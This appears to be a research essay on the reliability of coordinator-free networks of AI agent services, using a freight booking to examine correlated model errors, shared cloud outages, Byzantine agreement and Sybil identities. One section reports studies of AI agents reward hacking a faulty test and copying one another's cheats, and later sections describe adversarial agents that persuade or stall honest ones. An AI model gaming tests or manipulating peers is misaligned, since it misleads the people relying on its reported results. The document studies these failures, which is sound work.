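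In the experiments, however, errors accumulated more slowly in the decentralised arrangement than in the centralised one. A likely reason is that agents accept a message more readily from a supervisor than from a peer, which would make β larger in the star. Huang and colleagues found something similar in two of their older systems, where a faulty agent that assigned work did more damage than one that carried it out. In one, the score for writing code was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

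A central checker replaces many small errors with a few large ones. This is an improvement if the checker is much more reliable than the services around it, but it looks worse when 1,000 importers share the same platform.

### Cheating that agents copy

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a design with no central agent, in which nobody assigns jobs and agents build on messages in a common store. When the researchers added an agent that failed at every step, the group lost only what that agent would have contributed. Work also continued when agents were absent for four steps out of five on average. But the failing agent returned only error messages, so it published nothing for the others to use. The test therefore does not show what happens when an agent publishes bad work that looks good.

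Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass, and instructions not to tailor its code to the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

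In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty and they had no teammate's cheat to copy.

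The label "accepted" came from an automatic check that was wrong, and readers of the record seem to have treated it as permission to copy. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An error at the centre can also spread this way, because one mistaken approval can influence everyone who reads the record.

A better checker did not fully stop cheating from spreading. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code was still there to copy, and it showed agents how to pass a test that honest code always failed. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop the spread. A central checker that blocks bad results but leaves them visible might stop only part of the harm.

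In another experiment by Vaid, cheating evidently spread without a centre to broadcast it. The experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission had a label. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

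Peers could also slow the spread of cheating. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In a smaller team experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. A network without a coordinator might limit cheating if its members can warn one another early, though a freight company may not want to tell its rivals about a flaw it has found.

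These rates shouldn't be applied directly to freight, because all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A network of services on different models would probably include some that resist copying a cheat, whereas a swarm on one susceptible model might have none.

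Separate ownership could also limit how far cheating spreads, because services reached through A2A normally keep their code hidden, while Vaid's agents could read one another's. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Secrecy stops an importer from inspecting a customs service, but it may also stop other services from copying that service's shortcuts. Firms that pooled their past work in a shared library to save on computing costs would lose that protection.

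## Whether separately run services are independent in fact

Backups and majority votes help only if the services fail for different reasons, and separate ownership doesn't guarantee that. Two customs services that rent the same model may both return the wrong code for the drills, and two insurers that rent from the same cloud provider both go offline when it does. An importer who pays for the second service gets no protection against these common-cause failures.

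### What shared errors do to a majority vote

Suppose an importer asks three customs services for a tariff code and takes the answer that at least two of them give, and each service is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least two services are wrong on the same request about 0.7% of the time, according to the voting arithmetic used in the case for removing the coordinator.

Now suppose that 30% of each service's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a misleading entry in a tariff database they all use. All three services then err together on 1.5% of requests (0.3 × 0.05). The other errors remain independent, at about 3.5% per service, and produce a wrong majority in about 0.36% of requests (3 × 0.035² × 0.965 + 0.035³). The total is about 1.9%, so in 10,000 bookings the importer would get about 186 wrong codes instead of 73.

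| Services voting | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if 30% of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.5% |

Going from three services to nine makes a wrong majority about 200 times less likely if errors are independent. If 30% of errors are shared, it becomes only about a fifth less likely, and adding more services cannot reduce the rate below 1.5%.

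Shared errors also make agreement less informative. When errors are independent, all three services are wrong in fewer than 2% of the cases where the majority is wrong, so one service nearly always disagrees, which can prompt a second look. When 30% of errors are shared, all three are wrong in about 80% of such cases.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers worried about this long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

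In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If failures were independent, only about 126 shared failures would be expected from the programs' individual failure rates.

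About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them, but some parts of the problem may be hard for everyone.

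Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used the same specification, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points,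 which is sometimes larger than necessary.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for single programs to 131 for teams of three. But one program failed on 10,469 tests, while the other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. The worst team still failed on 419 tests, because a team can't outvote a fault that two of its three members share.

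Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting is achieved in practice. They had 12 models, many of them now old, write solutions to 224 programming problems. Teams of three programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and teams from a single model achieved 27%. Using different programming languages or prompts made much less difference than mixing models. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a program had to accept. In freight, the equivalent might be an unusual cargo, for which an importer would most want a second opinion.

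### Language models that share wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

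Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. An error in the answer key can also cause two models to be marked wrong for the same correct answer. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on their errors, so common origins probably matter too. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. An importer who hires the best customs service and keeps the second-best as a backup may therefore have two services that make unusually similar mistakes.

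Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently, 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Similarly, 20 insurers might all refuse an importer's harmless cargo, and the importer might mistake this for 20 independent judgements.

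Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

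where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means no link between two judges' errors, and 1 means the judges always err together. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same φ, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. People often disagree on these items, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

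These measurements suggest that the voting example was not pessimistic in assuming that 30% of errors are shared. That share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29, while Kohli's figure was 0.39, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 newer models on two sets of questions.

Chen's main point is that even estimates based on correlations between pairs of models understate how often all the models fail at once. On 330 maths problems, 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17, or 5.2%, compared with about 2% predicted from those correlations. A vote that picks one of the models' answers could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of these problems. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate at which all the models fail could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

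*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is weaker evidence for shared errors than its title suggests. The researchers gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected that answers to the same request score as similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded the 80% mark that Jiang and colleagues had used. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect survived this stricter comparison. But neither paper measures how often services are wrong together, since two similar slogans can both be good.

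### Two outages in late 2025

Services can also share infrastructure unrelated to AI. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power from groups of data centres called regions, the most popular of which is Northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a disruption there lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19 until 2:20 p.m. the next day. DynamoDB, a database that many other services use, returned errors for about the first three hours. Later that morning, connections began failing in the system that distributes traffic among servers.

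InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) attributes an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) to a hidden defect in the software that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, an Amazon database. Programs could no longer find the database, and other services that relied on it failed too. The outage also disabled the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

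A month later, on November 18, a fault at Cloudflare affected OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude at the same time. Cloudflare delivers web pages from data centres around the world and serves about 20% of all websites. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) put the downtime at about five and a half hours. A firm that used Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both, although different companies train and run them.

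Cloudflare's many data centres didn't prevent this. A change to a database's permissions had doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare detect bots. The file then went to every machine in the network, where it exceeded a limit in the software and crashed it, according to a post-mortem by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (quoted in Willison, 2025). Converge Digest reports that the fault also disrupted logins to Cloudflare's control panel, so some customers may have had trouble changing their settings when they needed to.

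One such outage can take a service and its backup offline together for much longer than independent failures would. Suppose two insurers are each offline 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are offline at once for about 13 minutes a year (0.005² of 8,760 hours). If 14.5 of each insurer's 44 hours come from the same cloud outage, both are offline at once for about 14.6 hours.

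Coordinators have this problem too. An importer's agent that keeps two insurers on its list gains little if both run in Northern Virginia. But a platform that coordinates many bookings could require every insurer to disclose its cloud and its model, then choose backups that differ in both. In a network without a coordinator, a routing service would have to ask each insurer and trust the answer, because agents that use A2A hide their internal workings and the service couldn't easily check. A freight exchange could provide much of the same benefit without directing any work by requiring its members to disclose this information.

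### How decentralised token networks are

A blockchain-based AI network may still depend on a single supplier, even though many computers hold copies of its ledger. Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, uses the phrase "illusion of decentralized AI" for projects that look decentralised while insiders or central providers keep control of essential operations, such as training models or updating the protocol.

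Blockchains are too slow to run most AI models, so in a comparison of ten projects, only Cortex runs its models on the ledger itself. SingularityNET's services run on external servers, and its ledger handles listings and payments. A hundred services on that ledger could all rent servers in the same AWS region, and an outage there would stop them all while the ledger kept working.

Control can also be more concentrated than one would expect from the number of participants. SingularityNET combines votes by token holders with oversight from its foundation. In 2024 it announced a merger with two other large projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, that would replace their separate tokens with one and place all three networks under a single governance structure.

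Voting by token has a further weakness, because token holders may not use the services. Mafrur cites an analysis of 891 tokens on the Ethereum blockchain, which found that their average use for the stated purpose had fallen by 90% since 2017 while speculation grew. Traders who plan to sell their tokens soon have little reason to care whether the network could survive a later outage.

Mafrur's argument is mainly about how the projects are built and governed. To test it on a particular network, a researcher would need to find how few holders own most of the stake (the tokens that members lock up to take part), how few validators do most of the scoring of services, and how many nodes use the same cloud. A network can be concentrated by one of these measures and not by another. If 1,000 people each ran one node with equal stakes, no one would dominate the stake, but if 600 of those nodes were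 in Northern Virginia, one outage there could take all 600 offline.

### Deliberate diversity of models

Defenders of networks without a coordinator can reply that independence should be a design goal. Knight and Leveson made a similar suggestion in 1986, observing that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make backups differ.

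Mixing models does help. Besides the gain that Nogueira and colleagues measured, Chen found that an ensemble of different models beat repeated answers from one model when the quality was the same. But the condition of equal quality matters. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows why. If two services have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both err is

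p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. One method of reading gave an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies those correlations to an importer whose first customs service is wrong 5% of the time.

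| Second customs service | Its error rate | Correlation | Both services err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 1.96% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 5% | 0.26 | 1.49% |
| Different family, less accurate | 8% | 0.26 | 1.94% |
| Fully independent | 5% | 0 | 0.25% |

An equally accurate model from another family reduces joint errors by about a quarter, but nearly all of that benefit disappears if the second model errs 8% of the time. The actual benefit was similarly modest. Both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. Under a second method of reading the verdicts, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

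A model's brand is therefore a poor guide to whether it makes a good backup. The overlap in failures varies much more between particular pairs. Nogueira and colleagues scored this overlap, with 0 meaning no more than chance, and got 0.80 for one pair and 2.40 for another. But finding a good pair requires testing both services on the same cases and knowing the right answers.

Gorbett and colleagues show that a tester can find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. If two services both accept "61 is larger than 72" and also both accept "61 is smaller than 72", each must have made an error. But if both accept the first claim and reject the second, this test can't detect their errors, because neither service contradicts itself.

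Checking an answer with a different method might add more independence than using a different model. An importer of drills could check a model's tariff code against past customs rulings, or ask a human broker about expensive shipments. All three methods would still fail together if the importer's description of the drills was wrong.

### Models that operators run themselves

The other reply is that firms don't have to rent models from the same few AI companies. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. An insurer that ran one on its own servers would have kept it working through both 2025 outages, though customers who reached the insurer through Cloudflare might still have lost contact.

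Such an insurer could be less reliable on its own and still make a better backup. Suppose two insurers run their own servers and each is offline 1% of the time, twice as much as the cloud customers in the earlier example. If they fail independently, both are offline at once for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 14.6 hours for the two that shared a cloud outage. But each firm is offline for 44 more hours a year than it would be in the cloud, so a firm that considers only its own service would probably choose the cloud.

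When an AI company updates a model that 50 firms rent, a new flaw can reach all 50 on the same day. Firms that run their own copies can update at different times, so the first to find a problem can warn the others. But they also install fixes at different times, and some may never install them.

But the firms may still make the same errors. All 15 models that Gorbett and colleagues tested were open-weight, as were those on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When two leaderboard models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about three times as often as chance would predict. If two customs services download the same model and give it the same description of the drills, they will usually return the same code, even if their servers are in different countries.

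## Whether services can agree among themselves when some are faulty

The votes described so far all had someone to count them, such as the importer who compared three tariff codes. Without a coordinator, services sometimes have to settle a question among themselves. Each service then counts the votes for itself, and their counts can differ.

Suppose three services vote on whether the drills should sail on the Alma or the Berta. The insurance service votes for the Alma and the payment service for the Berta. The routing service has a Byzantine fault, so it may send its neighbours different messages. It sends the insurance service a vote for the Alma and the payment service a vote for the Berta. The insurance service counts two votes to one for the Alma and covers the cargo on that ship. The payment service counts two votes to one for the Berta and pays for space there. The drills sail on the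 Berta uninsured, even though the insurance and payment services both worked correctly.

A chair who collected the votes and announced the result would prevent this, because everyone would act on the same count. Without a chair, the services can compare what they heard, but whether this works depends on how many services there are.

### One liar among three services

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, considered a group whose members send messages to one another in pairs. They wanted a procedure that gives all the honest members the same record of what every member reported, and a correct record of what the honest ones reported. They proved that with unsigned messages, a group can guarantee this despite B Byzantine members only if it has at least

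3B + 1

members in all. It takes four members to withstand one Byzantine member, seven to withstand two and 31 to withstand ten. According to a later note on the paper, engineers had generally assumed until then that three computers could tolerate one faulty one.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives a short argument for why three services are too few. In freight terms, suppose the routing service alone chooses the ship and announces it to the other two. Honest listeners must use the ship it named if it is honest, and must still use the same ship as each other if it is lying.

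The insurance service receives "Alma" from the routing service. It then checks with the payment service, which replies that the routing service sent "Berta". Either the payment service is misreporting what it received, or the routing service named two different ships. The insurance service receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to make the same choice. If the payment service is faulty, the right choice is the Alma, because a working routing service named it, so the insurance service must choose the Alma in both cases. By the same reasoning, a payment service that did receive "Berta" must always choose the Berta. So when the routing service is faulty, the two working services use different ships. Pease and colleagues proved that no number of further messages can solve this.

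Adding the customs service as a fourth member solves it. The routing service sends a ship's name to each of the other three, and each of them forwards the name it received to the other two. Suppose the routing service sends "Alma" to two of them and "Berta" to the third. All three end up with two reports of the Alma and one of the Berta, so they all choose the Alma. If the routing service works correctly and one of the other three forwards the wrong name, the remaining two still have two correct reports each. The working services act on the same answer, although they may never find out which service was faulty.

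The number of messages grows quickly as the group tolerates more liars. When one service announces one ship this way, a group of four that tolerates one liar exchanges nine messages. A group of seven that tolerates two exchanges 156, and a group of ten that tolerates three exchanges 3,609. Rough agreement requires just as many members. Lamport and colleagues show that the same minimum applies to generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

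The procedure also assumes that every member can message every other. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, cite a further condition for networks in which some members can't. The number of Byzantine members must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. The coordinator-free Hamburg booking is mostly a chain, so removing one service in the middle would split it. Its connectivity is therefore 1, and it can't guarantee agreement if even one service is Byzantine. To withstand one, it would have to stay connected after losing any two services, which would require many more direct links between the firms.

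### Signed messages

The argument about three services works only if the payment service can lie about what it heard. If the routing service signs its announcement cryptographically, the payment service can't invent a message about the Berta, because it has no signed copy to show. If the routing service signs two messages, one naming each ship, the other two services can exchange them, see the contradiction and fall back on a default, such as cancelling the booking.

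Pease and colleagues proved that with signatures nobody can forge, honest members can always get the same record, however many of the others are Byzantine. If they then decide by majority vote, the honest members must outnumber the rest, so a network with B Byzantine members needs at least 2B + 1 members in total. This is probably why the later note on the paper gives 2B + 1 as the number needed with signatures.

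Signatures take little computation, so independently run services have little reason to do without them. Under A2A, a firm can already sign its agent card, but that signature covers only the card. The services would also have to sign their answers in a form they could pass on to others.

### Safety and liveness

A group can also fail by never deciding. Computer scientists distinguish safety, meaning the group never reaches a wrong agreement, from liveness, meaning it reaches some agreement in time. A group of services that never books a ship to carry the drills from Vietnam satisfies safety but not liveness.

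Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a system for running several copies of a service on different computers. It stays safe as long as fewer than a third of the copies are Byzantine, however slow the network is. Liveness also requires that delays don't keep growing indefinitely, because an earlier theorem rules out guaranteed agreement when messages can take any length of time. Castro and Liskov didn't make safety depend on this assumption because an attacker can usually slow down an honest computer more easily than take it over. A system that expels slow members might therefore expel honest ones until at least a third of the remaining copies are Byzantine.

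Their system also gives a more intuitive reason for the bound. In a group of four with one possible fault, a member has to go ahead with three answers, because the fourth may never arrive. But the missing answer may come from a slow but honest member, so one of the three may be a lie. The two honest answers would still outnumber it. In a group of three, the member would have to go ahead with two answers, one of which might be a lie.

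The system has a leader, called the primary, which proposes the order in which to handle requests. The other members check its messages against one another's and replace it if it seems to have failed. The primary does part of a coordinator's work, but it is not a single point of failure and cannot overrule the other members. A file system built this way ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one.

Castro and Liskov's guarantee has two conditions that AI services often don't meet. The first is that members fail independently, but services that share a model may fail together. The second is that members are deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always produces the same result. Two language models can describe a cargo correctly in different words, and a program that looks for matching replies would treat this as a disagreement. Services could still use such a program for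 short, fixed answers like the name of a ship, but for anything that takes judgement, they may have to discuss the question until they agree.

### Agents that talk until they agree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language-model agents can agree on a number when some of them are faulty. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number to all the others with a short justification, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without agreement. An agreement was valid only if all the honest agents had the same number and one of them had started with it.

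Only 41.6% of 600 runs without any faulty agents ended in valid agreement, even though the agents had no reason to prefer one number to another and could have adopted the lowest starting number. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

The wording of the instructions also affected how often groups agreed. In runs with no faulty agents, groups using the larger of the two models reached valid agreement 75.4% of the time when the instructions didn't mention faulty agents, and 59.1% when they warned that some might be present. It is sensible for agents in an open network to distrust strangers, but that distrust might make agreement harder.

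Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four faulty agents to groups of eight honest ones. Even one faulty agent sharply reduced the rate of agreement. The faulty agents damaged liveness much more than safety, since most failed runs ran out of time and the honest agents rarely settled on a wrong answer.

The stopping rule may explain some of the deadlock. A group of twelve with four faulty agents needed eight votes to stop, so if the faulty agents never voted to stop, all eight honest agents had to do so in the same round. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because with one faulty agent, the votes of six of the eight honest agents were enough.

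Deadlock is the better way for a freight booking to fail, because the importer can see that nothing has happened and call someone. But it also makes sabotage easy, since a rival can delay the drills just by keeping the discussion going, without persuading anyone of anything false. The services could agree beforehand that the importer decides if they haven't settled by noon, but the importer would then be acting as the chair.

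These results are from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small models from one family. The larger reached valid agreement in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what much stronger models would do. Berdoz and colleagues also tried only one strategy for the faulty agents, which had to send everyone the same message and so couldn't use the routing service's trick. The agents had nothing at stake, whereas real firms would care which ship they agreed on, which might make them more willing to compromise or more stubborn.

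Results were more encouraging in the naming game described earlier, where groups of agents settled on a common letter. The agents earned points for matching a partner, and none had to recognise when the whole group had agreed. Services may find it easier to form a shared convention over many bookings than to reach a decision that several firms need by noon.

### Discarding the extreme values

Anand and Pappas set 15 honest agents a similar task and added a growing number of faulty ones. By the 3B + 1 bound, 15 honest members can withstand up to seven Byzantine ones, but the agents often failed to agree even with fewer than seven. Extra time didn't help, as no group with six faulty agents agreed in 10, 20 or 30 rounds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable procedure exists but not that agents will find it by talking.

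Anand and Pappas then applied a filter from the 1980s to the agents' messages. If B agents may be faulty, the filter removes the B lowest and B highest numbers that each agent receives. The agent sees only the remaining numbers and bases its next proposal on them.

Suppose five services have to agree on how many days the drills will take to reach Hamburg, and one of them is faulty. The other four propose 32, 34, 35 and 37 days. The faulty one sends 60 to the insurance service and 5 to the payment service. For simplicity, assume that each service's next proposal is the average of the numbers it sees.

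| | Insurance service | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers received | 32, 34, 35, 37, 60 | 5, 32, 34, 35, 37 |
| Next proposal without the filter | 39.6 | 28.6 |
| Numbers left after removing the lowest and highest | 34, 35, 37 | 32, 34, 35 |
| Next proposal with the filter | 35.3 | 33.7 |

Without the filter, the faulty service pushes the two honest services' proposals 11 days apart. With it, they are 1.7 days apart, and both are within the range of the honest estimates. With one faulty service, any number the filter keeps must lie between two honest numbers or equal one of them. Further rounds bring the honest services' proposals closer together.

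In the experiment, the filter raised the agreement rate to about 100%. It also worked when Anand and Pappas set it to remove six numbers from each end but fewer than six agents were faulty. In a ten-run test with no faulty agents, it raised agreement from 60% to 100%, apparently because it left the agents a narrower range to choose from. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Berdoz and colleagues, because Anand and Pappas counted any shared number as valid, even one that no honest agent had started with.

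The model was a small version of Llama 3.2. The faulty agents were easy to filter out because their instructions told them to push towards the ends of the range and didn't mention the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range. In the freight example, a service seeking a late delivery date could propose 37 every time.

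The filter has two further drawbacks for freight. It removes extreme numbers whether or not they are true. If only one service has information about a port strike and proposes 60 days because of it, the filter discards that estimate before it reaches the others. This loses the sort of local knowledge that is supposed to make separate services valuable. The filter also needs answers with a meaningful order. Tariff codes are numbers, but a code halfway between two others may be for a different product.

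### Scoring other services' answers

When answers have no natural order, a service needs another way to decide which ones to ignore. One earlier method gives more weight to agents that report more confidence, but a lying agent can claim to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) has the receiver do the scoring instead.

Under this method, each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It then receives its neighbours' answers and scores them with its own model, ignoring any confidence the neighbours claim. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a fixed number, but only those that score below its own. It then revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats. For example, an agent might score its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With a limit of one, it would discard only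 the answer scored 0.3. With a limit of three, it would discard the answers scored 0.6 and 0.3 but keep the one scored 0.9.

Lee and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics with four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol and three adversarial ones. The honest agents answered every problem correctly before they communicated. After six rounds, they were right 93% of the time with receiver-side scoring, compared with 10% under the method that trusts reported confidence. Three adversarial agents out of seven is more than the 3B + 1 bound allows, but Pease and colleagues required a guarantee against every possible behaviour, and Lee and colleagues tried only one kind of attack. An agent can also check a mathematical answer by working through the problem, but the insurance service can't work out for itself which ship the routing service named.

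In that test, the honest agents would have done best by not communicating at all. Communication helped more when the agents' abilities differed. On a set of 500 maths problems, in a fully connected group with four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one adversary, the weaker agents improved from 42% to 55% and the stronger ones from 68% to 72%. With this method, seven agents make 91 calls to their models over six rounds, compared with seven if each answers once.

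Receiver-side scoring depends on the receiver's judgement. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong. The adversaries were also fairly crude, since they repeated wrong answers from a weaker model and claimed full confidence. A more persuasive adversary might do better. Reid and colleagues describe research on debates between agents in which a minority controlled by an attacker used confident reasoning to lead the others to the attacker's chosen conclusion.

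### Agreement on a false answer

Even a perfect agreement procedure guarantees only that the honest members act on the same answer. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they didn't define a bad plan and instead assumed that the generals would combine their opinions by a sensible method, such as a majority vote. If most of the loyal generals wrongly believe they can beat the enemy, they will all attack and lose.

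The same can happen with the drills if five of seven customs services share a flawed model and outvote the two that are right. All seven will record the same wrong code. None of the five has lied or sent different messages to different neighbours, so nothing in the procedure reveals the problem. The bound assumes that the group knows the largest number of members that can be faulty at once, but a single shared flaw can exceed any such limit. The agreement may also do harm, because an importer who sees seven matching codes has less reason to check them than one who sees five against two.

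### One operator with many identities

A group can also lose its protection if it doesn't know how many separate firms its members belong to. For example, a group of six honest firms and one dishonest firm can tolerate two Byzantine members. If the dishonest firm registers two more services under other names, three of the group's nine members are faulty, and tolerating three requires at least ten members. With seven names in total, the dishonest firm can outvote the other six.

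*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this tactic its usual name and showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pass as several, except under assumptions that no large network could meet. Making every applicant solve a difficult computing puzzle does not prevent this, because a firm with 100 times the computing power of the smallest member can solve 100 puzzles and obtain 100 identities. The group also has to test every applicant at the same moment, because otherwise a firm can solve one puzzle, register, and use the same computers for the next. Letting existing members vouch for new ones fails too, because if it takes three members to admit a newcomer, three dishonest members can admit as many false ones as they like.

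Existing networks of agents show signs of this problem. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people. That is nearly 90 agents per person, though running several agents isn't in itself deceptive.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a system of public registries where agents can list themselves and receive reviews. It attracted more than 170,000 agents across three blockchains between late January and mid-May 2026. An owner's account can't review the owner's agent, but the owner can open another account and review it from there. The researchers traced reviewers' accounts to the accounts that first sent them money, and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably belonging to coordinated groups.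 On the blockchain with the highest share, removing the flagged reviews left 87% of the rated agents with no reviews. Unrelated people can get their first money from the same source, so shared funding doesn't prove that accounts have a single owner. But many of the accounts also moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores with the same labels.

A network can make false identities less useful by giving newcomers very little weight. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, takes this approach and acknowledges its limit. If a newcomer has a hundredth of a full member's vote, 1,000 newcomers together have as much influence as ten full members, and a program can create 1,000 agents at almost no cost. The proposal therefore also calls for registration fees and limits on how quickly anyone can create identities. Refundable deposits would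 have a similar effect, although they favour whoever has the most money.

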